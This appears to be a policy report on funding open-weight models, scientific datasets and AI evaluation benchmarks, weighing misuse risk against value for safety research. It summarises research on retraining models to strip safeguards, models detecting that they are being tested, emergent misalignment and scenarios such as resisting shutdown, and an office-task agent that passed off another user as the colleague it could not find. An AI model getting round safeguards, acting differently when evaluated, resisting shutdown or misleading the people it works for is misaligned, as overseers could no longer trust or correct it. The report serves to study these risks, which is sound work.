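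According to the same framework, the danger from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Many grant-funded models are small enough for ordinary computers, so more people could misuse them, but companies also give away better models of that size. In the tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus averaged 44% on programming and mathematics, while Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size averaged 69%.

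Developers are trying to build safeguards that still work after a model is released, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to resist later changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which used some of these techniques. As a test, OpenAI retrained the models for harmful purposes and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Other researchers have disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, so it is uncertain how well such protection would hold against a determined attacker.

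### How far open models trail closed ones

The time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and in an open-weight one is a warning period. AISI points out that defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare during this period, before others get the same abilities without safeguards. A grant that shortened it would make dangerous capabilities spread sooner.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and closed models on a broad index of test scores. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between 3 December 2026 and the date a publicly available closed model first scored as high. The strongest, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November, because the gap grows each day until a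 better open model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Broad index | 93 days for the best model |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
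| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

The Mozilla figure comes from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and the more recent hacking figure from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI. Both hacking estimates are longer than the lag on Raschka's index. AISI also found that the hacking gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or accidentally train on its questions, so the private figure may be closer to the real gap.

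Grant-funded models such as Apertus and OLMo have no direct effect on any of these figures, because the best open model determines the lag and companies make all the best ones. These companies include Moonshot, Amazon and the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026.

Scientists' choices suggest that company models also account for much of the growth in the use of open-weight models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million research articles for the language models that researchers used. Among papers that relied on a single model family, the share using an open-weight family reached 44% in 2026. Recent growth came from Chinese families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. Many scientists, the group that public funders most want to serve, therefore already use weights that companies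 supply for free.

Funded work could still shorten the lag indirectly if the companies behind the best open models used its data or methods. Suppose a public dataset let Moonshot release its next model a week earlier. Defenders would lose a week of warning, about 3% to 6% of the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI measured. That loss matters, but it is small compared with the effect of the companies' own decisions about what to publish and when.

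### Permanent releases and growing funds

The case against these grants rests mostly on harm they could do in the future. A funder cannot take back an open release, but it can correct a mistaken refusal by paying for the same project a year later. This is a good reason for caution with a model that might add a new danger. It is a much weaker reason with a model like Apertus, because people have already downloaded stronger models that cannot be taken back either.

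Data and published methods can remain useful long after the model they came with is out of date. According to heise online's *Apertus tested*, the Swiss team trained Apertus mainly on open collections, including FineWeb, StarCoder and part of Common Pile, a successor to The Pile. Ibrahim reports that other groups have built more than 100 derivative versions of Apertus, including one from a Singaporean project for Southeast Asian languages. Fully open projects also publish information that companies withhold. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

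The data and methods from a fully open grant are therefore likely to add the most beyond what would have existed anyway, for good and for harm. Their known users are mostly public projects and small companies, which are far from the frontier. But a frontier developer could use a published method without telling anyone, so the known cases may understate the spillover.

Funds may also grow, and the comparison with Kimi K2.5 suggests that they might need to grow only a little to match the best open-weight models. The Swiss programme already had more computing power for its model than Moonshot needed for a much stronger one. If a fund added licensed data, extensive reinforcement learning and experienced staff, a publicly funded model might catch up within one or two training cycles. Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion, more than 16 times the OLMo grant. If a funded model became the best open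 one, its release date would determine the lag.

Companies could also stop releasing their weights. Meta, whose LLaMA models did much to start the practice, offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If a ban or a change of strategy ended company releases, grant-funded models would have fewer rivals and their marginal risk would rise, though slowly at first, because people would keep the copies they had. A funded model would have to surpass Kimi K3.1 Pro before it gave anyone a new general ability.

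Funders can avoid most of this danger by deciding separately whether to fund a model and whether to publish it. The Singapore Consensus recommends testing open-weight models in the worst case, after someone has deliberately retrained them to do harm. A funder could require that test and compare the result with that of the strongest model already available for download. If the funded model were no more dangerous, the grantee could publish it. Otherwise, the fund could delay releasing the weights until defenders were ready, or give access only to approved researchers.

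### Scientific datasets

Data for a narrow scientific field is scarcer than general text, so a small grant can make more difference. The language model Apertus was trained on 15 trillion word fragments, and another few million dollars' worth of web text would hardly change what such a model can do. But suppose laboratories have published 10,000 measurements of how mutations change a certain family of proteins, and each new measurement costs $50. A $2 million grant would pay for 40,000 more, making the dataset five times as large. If progress in the field depends on those measurements, the grant could bring a capability forward by years.

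Nonprofit projects are also much closer to the frontier in biology than in general language models. The Arc Institute, an American research nonprofit that relies largely on donors, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA and was one of the largest biological models of its time. Apertus can be defended on the grounds that companies had already given away much stronger models, but no company had done so for models like Evo 2.

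As a precaution, the Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its model's training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on such viruses, many of whose genomes were already in public databases. Leaving out data that is already public therefore slows misuse without preventing it.

A funder has more control over data that does not exist yet. If a grant pays for new measurements of what makes a virus more harmful, nobody can get them elsewhere unless the grantee publishes them. The funder's most important safety decision may therefore be which measurements to pay for and whether to publish them, before any model exists.

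The same problem can arise in drug research. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had taken a model that normally steers drug design away from toxic molecules and reversed it to favour them. They had trained the model partly on public data. They made none of the molecules, and turning a design into a weapon would take chemicals, equipment and skill that a dataset does not supply. Still, the experiment shows that information collected to make medicines safer can also help people design poisons. The OpenAI Foundation's grants for data on how drug molecules behave in the body are worth checking for this risk, though most of that data is probably not very dangerous.

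Such a check need not remove much of the benefit, because the dangerous part of a biological dataset is often small and identifiable. A grantee could publish most of the measurements and give only vetted researchers access to the rest. Openness conditions as strict as the Foresight Institute's would prevent this, because a biology project would have to publish the measurements it ought to restrict. A text collection is harder to divide this way, since models learn general skills such as programming from the whole collection.

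## What does safety research gain from open models and data?

Open models let safety researchers run experiments that paid access to a closed model does not allow, such as retraining a model to see whether a safeguard holds. Models that companies release for free already meet most of this need. Grants help most when a study also needs the training data, or copies of the model saved partway through training, because few companies publish either. The models in these studies are small and add little risk, but findings about them may not hold for the most capable systems.

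A paid interface lets a researcher send text to a finished model and read the reply, which is enough to count dangerous answers. But if the model refuses to explain how to alter a virus, she cannot tell whether it has the knowledge to do so. With the weights, she can train the model not to refuse and then check whether its explanation is correct. For other questions, she needs the training data or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training.

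| Question | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| How often does the model give dangerous answers? | A paid interface |
| Does a safeguard survive retraining? | The weights, or an interface that allows retraining |
| Which internal signals never show up in the output? | The weights |
| When in training did a behaviour appear? | Checkpoints |
| Which texts did the model memorise? | The training data |
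| Would different data have made the model safer? | Data, code and enough computing power to train new versions |

### Leaving dangerous biology out

The nonprofit EleutherAI, which published The Pile, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test whether developers can keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The models differed mainly in how much biology the team had removed from that text.

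The team took 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats and used a language model to extract a list of telltale terms. Their strict filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a short final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them for training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

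The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50%, where guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

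The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the best earlier safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The same retraining restored none of the filtered knowledge.

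This protection is modest in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But that barrier disappears once somebody publishes a good collection, as the retraining of Evo 2 on virus genomes showed.

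O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their prompts. The models did well on a new set of 1,000 questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer, so web search could give a model the information that filtering had kept out. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both retrained and given the text. The experiment covered only small models without chat training, and answering quiz questions is very different from making a weapon.

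Filtering also seems to do little against harmful tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for attitudes that a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

### Tracing behaviour back to training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misbehaving AI teaches models to misbehave. They reused the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline, which saved most of a training run that takes about 20,000 processor-hours. They trained one new model without most of the text about AI. Two others received extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

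The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as resisting shutdown. The synthetic documents covered only some of the scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
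| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement extended to scenarios that the documents did not cover. It also persisted after all four models went through the same further training on conversations that Ai2 had published with Olmo 3. When the team instructed these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The improvement came with an average drop of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven tests of ability.

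A model's choice between two written options reveals little about how it would act during a long task, and the team could not afford to repeat the training runs to check for chance variation. They write that the paper would not exist without open work by EleutherAI, Ai2 and others. That is good evidence that open work made this one study possible, though acknowledgements tend to overstate such contributions.

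*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) relied on checkpoints to examine whether models detect that they are being tested, which could make safety tests misleading. The study compared a model's internal activity when a prompt mentioned a real user with its activity when a prompt mentioned an AI evaluator, then checked whether the same difference separated real conversations from benchmark questions. All six models scored above 0.7 on this separation at their best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

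Only 0.2% to 6.1% of the models' answers showed any sign of this awareness, so a researcher with only a paid interface would have missed most of the signal. Ai2 had published Olmo 3 at four stages of training, which let Heidari and colleagues see where the signal came from. It was already present after the first stage, before any training for conversation. It grew stronger when the model learned from example conversations and then stayed about the same. This suggests that developers who want to remove it should look at the early stages.

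The probe may partly detect simpler differences in style and topic between benchmark questions and real conversations. The team showed that a random internal direction did not separate the two, but that does not rule out this explanation.

Research on memorisation needs the data as well. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested methods for tracing bad behaviour in Llama and Qwen models to particular training examples. The researchers had to plant bad examples because nobody knows which examples in a real training set cause the behaviour.

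In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted text on a larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data containing book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each inserted a random number of times from 0 to 256. For the same number of copies, models memorised text less well when the training set was larger. In the smaller models, memorisation of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. Developers who cannot remove private data can therefore protect it by placing it early in training.

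*Hubble* also shows how little outsiders can learn without the data. Wei and colleagues tested standard methods for guessing whether a model had seen a passage in training. The methods were nearly perfect for passages that appeared 64 times but hardly better than chance for those that appeared once. An American public computing programme and NVIDIA gave the project 200,000 processor-hours.

### How many studies depend on open models

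Nobody appears to have counted how much published safety research uses open models, but *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) did this for language research in general. It used a language model to extract the models named in 74,029 papers. Of those published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model, 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and many used both. At the three main conferences in 2026, the open-weight share reached 88%.

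Safety research probably relies on open weights at least as much, because so much of it involves altering models' internals. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of about a thousand findings about AI models from one leading conference, reports that most findings from such interventions came from open models. A reasonable range for the share of safety papers that rely on open weights is therefore 55% to 90%.

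Grant-funded models account for a small part of this. Among the papers Dong and colleagues counted that used open-weight models, about two-thirds used Meta's and 38% used Alibaba's. DeepSeek's models ranked fifth, at 17%, so Ai2's and EleutherAI's must each have appeared in fewer. If a tenth of the safety papers that use open-weight models use a grant-funded one, which is a guess, those papers would make up 5% to 9% of all safety papers.

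Individual safety studies fit this pattern. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used 23 open-weight models, all from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) looked for safety mechanisms inside models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Neither study needed a grant-funded model, and another general-purpose open-weight model would have added little to either.

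Companies usually don't release enough for researchers to study training, because they publish at most an early and a final version of a model and keep the data secret. A fund that wants to help safety research would therefore do better to pay for data, checkpoints and sets of matched models than for a stronger chatbot. This would also avoid most of the danger of releasing a powerful model.

### Controlled access to closed models

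Researchers can do some of this work on closed models if the developer lets them. OpenAI has let customers pay to retrain its models on their own examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers then tried to correct the models by training them on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Afterwards, one GPT-4o model gave almost no bad answers on the standard test, but still misbehaved on two of eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding task.

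Company staff can run such experiments on models that outsiders cannot access without the company's help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, repeated them on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That model developed the same problem, which suggests that ordinary safety training neither causes nor prevents it.

Controlled access has a clear safety advantage over open weights because a developer can withdraw it. But it gives the developer power over its critics. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, objects to letting the people who build a model decide who may study it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). EleutherAI grew out of that objection. It had a budget of under $3 million and support from Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network.

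Developers also shut down closed models, after which other researchers can no longer repeat experiments on them through an official interface. Dong and colleagues found that, among papers using a closed model from the three big developers, about 72% relied on a version since marked for retirement, and a third on one already shut down. Developers also block some requests about biology and chemistry, which can keep out researchers who study the dangers in those fields.

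Shared facilities help universities that cannot afford the hardware to run large models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF funds at Northeastern University, runs these models on shared computers and lets researchers remotely inspect and change the models' internal activity. But it mostly serves open-weight models, so it still depends on developers releasing them.

Tinker, a commercial service from the American company Thinking Machines, works in a similar way for retraining open-weight models. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* points out that companies could use the same design internally, so fewer of their researchers would need direct access to sensitive weights. (Redwood had early access to the product.) If developers agreed, the design could also let outsiders study closed models without being able to copy them.

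None of these arrangements would have allowed the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, which required training matched models from scratch. A developer could run that experiment itself, and several have mentioned filtering their data, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### From small models to frontier systems

By the usual rule of thumb, each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, roughly one three-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Rathi and Radford (2026) provide the best evidence that filtering would still work on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that filtering was more effective for larger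 models.

For the largest model, removing whole documents made training about 30 times less efficient at teaching medicine, while removing individual word fragments made it 7,000 times less efficient. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, so the first figure is more relevant. But even the largest of these models was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford are concerned that models which learn efficiently could pick up a subject from a few documents that a filter misses. Frontier systems can also search the web and reason about what they find.

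Exact numbers are less likely than general patterns to carry over from small models to larger ones. In *Hubble*, the 8-billion-parameter models memorised text after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones, so a number of copies that is safe for a small model may be unsafe for a larger one. Heidari and colleagues cite evidence that awareness of being tested increases with model size. They also describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Studies of small models could therefore understate that problem.

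Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by finding an explanation in an open model and testing its prediction on a closed one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used checkpoints to show that models learn a narrow task before emergent misalignment appears, so stopping early avoids much of the harm. GPT-4o's checkpoints are not available, so the researchers slowed its learning to 3% of the original rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. The result fits the explanation but does not directly show what happened during GPT-4o's training.

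Larger open models would also narrow the gap. Ai2 reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size, so findings about it are likely to apply to many models in everyday use.

### What the Thinking Machines grants leave open

In August 2026 Thinking Machines, which had recently released its Inkling models with open weights, offered grants for safety research on open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists problems the company considers promising, and several follow directly from *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers still need filters that catch dangerous material, even when it has been reworded, without discarding much useful science. They also need safeguards that survive deliberate attacks and ordinary retraining.

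The company also asks whether training can produce differential progress within a single model, improving its skill at defending computers while hardly improving its skill at attacking them. Researchers would have to measure both skills, and check that the model is really weak at attack and that further training does not easily bring the skill back. The list also includes estimating how much harm a determined attacker could do with a released model, given more time, data or effort, which is the evidence missing from many disputes about marginal risk.

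*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out 16 technical challenges and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited. It also argues that the field needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Each Thinking Machines grant provides up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, which suits retraining experiments because it works on existing models. Even as cash, $50,000 would buy only about 17,000 processor-hours at $3 each, fewer than one training run used in the study by Tice and colleagues. Researchers studying what to leave out of a model from the start need a funder that can pay for several runs, or access to a public supercomputer.

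## Do grants for evaluation tools measure danger or give developers targets?

Grants for evaluation tools both measure danger and give developers targets, and the balance depends largely on what a test covers. Government institutes have used grant-funded tests of hacking and biology skills to examine models before release. Grant-funded tests of programming and office work show how quickly AI is improving at ordinary jobs. But researchers with money from the same funder have published tens of thousands of similar tasks for training AI. Either kind of test improves safety only if somebody acts on a bad result, which developers have done in a few cases.

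### How a test becomes a target

Some developers have made "if-then commitments", promises to take a step such as tightening security or pausing training if a model reaches a set level of ability. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, as Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* notes. If-then commitments mean little if nobody can measure the ability in question.

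Tests can also make a vague worry more precise. Coefficient Giving describes a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that an AI system matching top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey.

The same kind of test can speed up capabilities development. Developers try many changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its scores, so a harder test helps them find improvements that an easier one would miss.

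Testing and training are even more closely connected for AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. An agent benchmark contains tasks, a simulated computer to do them on, and a program that marks the results. Reinforcement learning needs the same three things. A developer can let a model attempt each task many times and reward the attempts that the program marks as correct. Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still write thousands of similar tasks.

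### Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do important real-world work. Experts disagreed about whether agents would soon outperform people in most professions, and most existing benchmarks could not settle this because they consisted of self-contained questions. The funder wanted tasks close to real jobs, including some that would take a human expert several hours, and scores that would rise gradually as agents improved. It had granted $25 million by July 2024.

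Two of the grants became controversial. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, and Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark, led by Graham Neubig, of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Together, the two grants made up about 6% of the programme.

Both professors also build agents. Narasimhan had helped create SWE-agent, which repairs software, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind a programming agent now called OpenHands. In July 2024 defun, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that money meant for safety was going to people advancing capabilities.

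When Open Philanthropy announced the programme, it acknowledged that benchmarks might hasten dangerous AI but judged that the benefits were greater. It excluded projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. It accepted that some grantees might improve agents incidentally, because every project had to test at least one agent on its new tasks, and a badly designed agent would make the underlying model look weaker than it was. At a webinar that month, Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy said he expected grantees to spend most of their effort on measurement.

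Before the programme opened, Ajeya Cotra, who led it, asked 47 senior people in AI safety for their opinion of it. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but said it could also convince people that such AI was near, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to measured abilities. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea.

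Cotra's survey was a more serious check than most funders make, but the numbers overstate the support. Cotra chose whom to ask, had a lot of influence over funding in the field, and did not make the survey anonymous. More than a third of respondents felt torn. One undecided respondent doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding once tests showed dangerous abilities.

### What the two grants produced

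The Carnegie Mellon grant led to a benchmark set in an imaginary software company. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes 175 tasks in which an agent writes code, fills in spreadsheets and messages simulated colleagues. Building the tasks took about 3,000 hours of work. An agent gets credit for partial progress, so one that earns three of a task's four points scores 37.5% instead of zero. The best model in the published results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro running in the OpenHands agent framework, completed 30.3% of the tasks.

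The benchmark also exposed behaviour that matters for safety. One agent could not find the right person in the company's chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

The agents did better at programming than at paperwork that most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because developers had concentrated on programming, partly since prominent benchmarks measured it and partly since there was plenty of public code to train on. If they are right, a good benchmark of office work could lead developers to put the same effort into it. The clearest later use so far is another test, *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on the imaginary company to examine agents with a much larger set of tools.

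The results of the Princeton grant are harder to trace. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the award to May 2024. Members of the Princeton group had already published SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix a real fault in an open-source program and the repair is checked with the program's own tests. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which has 619 tasks involving images, came out five months after the award, but it is uncertain whether this grant paid for it. The best system at the time solved 12.2% of those tasks. Anthropic later reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 59.0% on Anthropic's own version of the test.

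In April 2025 many of the same researchers released a training set, *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). They thank Open Philanthropy, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two US government agencies for funding, but do not say which Open Philanthropy grant they used. Their method takes a working program, introduces faults, and keeps each fault that makes at least one of the program's tests fail. It produced 50,137 tasks from 128 programs. The team recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving some of them and trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 5,016 of the successful attempts. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked tasks, rose from about 7% to 40.2%.

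The paper also introduced a new test, SWE-bench Multilingual, with 300 tasks in nine more programming languages. So one project the funder supported produced both a measuring tool and a much larger training tool.

A team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, did similar work and also acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built more than 8,100 training tasks from the recorded history of open-source programs. They trained another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on successful attempts at some of these tasks, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 34.4%. The score reached 51% when the model made 26 attempts at each problem and a system chose the best one. The team's stated aim was to improve open models.

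Other researchers still use both collections. *ThunderSync* (2026), which speeds up reinforcement learning for agents, trains on 50,908 tasks from SWE-smith. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains a small Alibaba model on 4,518 tasks from R2E-Gym, using OpenHands to generate the attempts and SWE-agent for the final test. Its researchers chose which version of the model to report partly by scores on 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the benchmark was a target as well as a measurement. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a broader move in the field from evaluation-only benchmarks towards training environments.

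These projects partly support defun's objection. Open Philanthropy's rules excluded agent design, but its money also supported data that made agents better. The effect on the most capable models was probably small. SWE-smith's tasks cost $1,360 to generate and took one researcher about 20 hours, so a frontier developer could easily have made its own. The trained model also scored well below the Claude model it learned from, which solved 58.2% of the same test. Smaller developers and academics gained most, so the projects mainly spread existing capabilities.

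SWE-bench has probably influenced the frontier more, but it came out in October 2023, seven months before the Princeton award. At the illustrative rates behind the break-even factor of 100, the Princeton grant would do net harm only if it saved developers more than about $105 million of ordinary capability work, or between four and five hours of progress. Under the harshest assumptions, that threshold falls to about $4 million. A benchmark that the whole industry adopts could exceed either amount, but the grant is responsible only for what it added to an existing target.

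A benchmark also becomes less informative when developers use it heavily as a target. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites an OpenAI article on why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability. It also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that software maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the benchmark. Funders of public benchmarks should therefore expect them to become less useful as warnings, while the training methods built around them stay in use.

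### Cybench and LAB-Bench

The same programme also paid for tests that directly measure dangerous abilities. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $2,937,000 for a project to benchmark agents' hacking skills, led by Percy Liang, whose team created Cybench. New York University received $2,077,350 for another test of cyber operations, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Together, these two grants were about three times as large as the disputed pair.

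Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest exercises take people days to solve. LAB-Bench, from the research nonprofit FutureHouse, tests skills used in biology laboratories, such as designing experimental protocols and interpreting figures. Coefficient Giving reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used both benchmarks to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

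Adoption by two governments is better evidence of a benefit than anything available for the office and programming benchmarks, but it does not show that the tests made anyone safer. Both tests measure early steps towards a catastrophe. Cybench, for example, does not test whether an agent can discover the kind of unknown flaw that elite hackers look for. A low score is reassuring because a model that fails the early steps is unlikely to manage the later ones, but a high score is ambiguous because the model may still fail later.

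LAB-Bench results were already becoming less reassuring by the time of those examinations. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories the testers used.

Hacking tests can become targets too, because developers have commercial reasons to improve the same skills for defence. But a benchmark limited to hacking is less useful for general AI development than a broad test of professional work, and much more useful to a government assessing a specific threat.

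The funder appears to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its second call, in early 2025, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. This time, new benchmarks had to measure abilities relevant to a global catastrophe. The funder preferred tests of hacking to tests of general programming, and recommended keeping some representative questions private.

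That change does not remove the dilemma for one of the call's main priorities, testing whether AI can do AI research. Under the first programme, Open Philanthropy had also given $863,143 for work on this to another Princeton team, led by Arvind Narayanan. Early warning of automated AI research would be extremely valuable. But the ability to do AI research is also one of those that frontier developers most want, and they would gladly use a good test of it to guide their work.

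### FrontierMath and Mechanize

Developers will pay for a hard test. One example is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems ranging from doctoral level to open research questions. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems when Epoch released it in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

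OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that the company had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that it was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it. The gap between that result and OpenAI's reported score does not prove that OpenAI misused its access, because the two tests may have differed in computing power and in the problems used. But outsiders could not fully rely on a score that the benchmark's sponsor had reported for its own model.

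A grant could have made some difference here even though a company was willing to pay, because a public-interest funder could have insisted that no developer saw the answers. Open Philanthropy later listed a $70,000 grant to Epoch for improvements to FrontierMath, which is tiny beside Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch as a whole. The case for larger grants is weaker for mathematics tests than for hacking tests, since a test of mathematical skill provides little direct evidence of danger and OpenAI evidently found FrontierMath useful.

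People who learn to build evaluations can take those skills into capability work. In April 2025 three former Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term aim is to automate all work. It builds simulated work tasks on which AI companies can train and test agents. Private investors backed the company, and its founders might have started it without working at Epoch. But they had spent years at a grant-funded institute studying which tasks AI could and could not do, and that knowledge is useful for deciding what to train AI on next. A funder counting an evaluation group's spillovers would need to include the work its staff do after they leave.

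### Safety scores that follow capability

Some benchmarks carry the label of safety but mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to detect them. The lead institution was the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose earlier test of the balance it puts into practice. The method has three steps:

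1. Collect the scores of many models on general capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of these scores that separates the models most widely. This combination, which statisticians call the first principal component, gives each model a single capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

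The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and –100% if one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank first, second, third and fourth in capability, but first, third, second and fourth in safety, the correlation is 80%.

The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The single capability score captured about 71% of the variation between models. Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low, while the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

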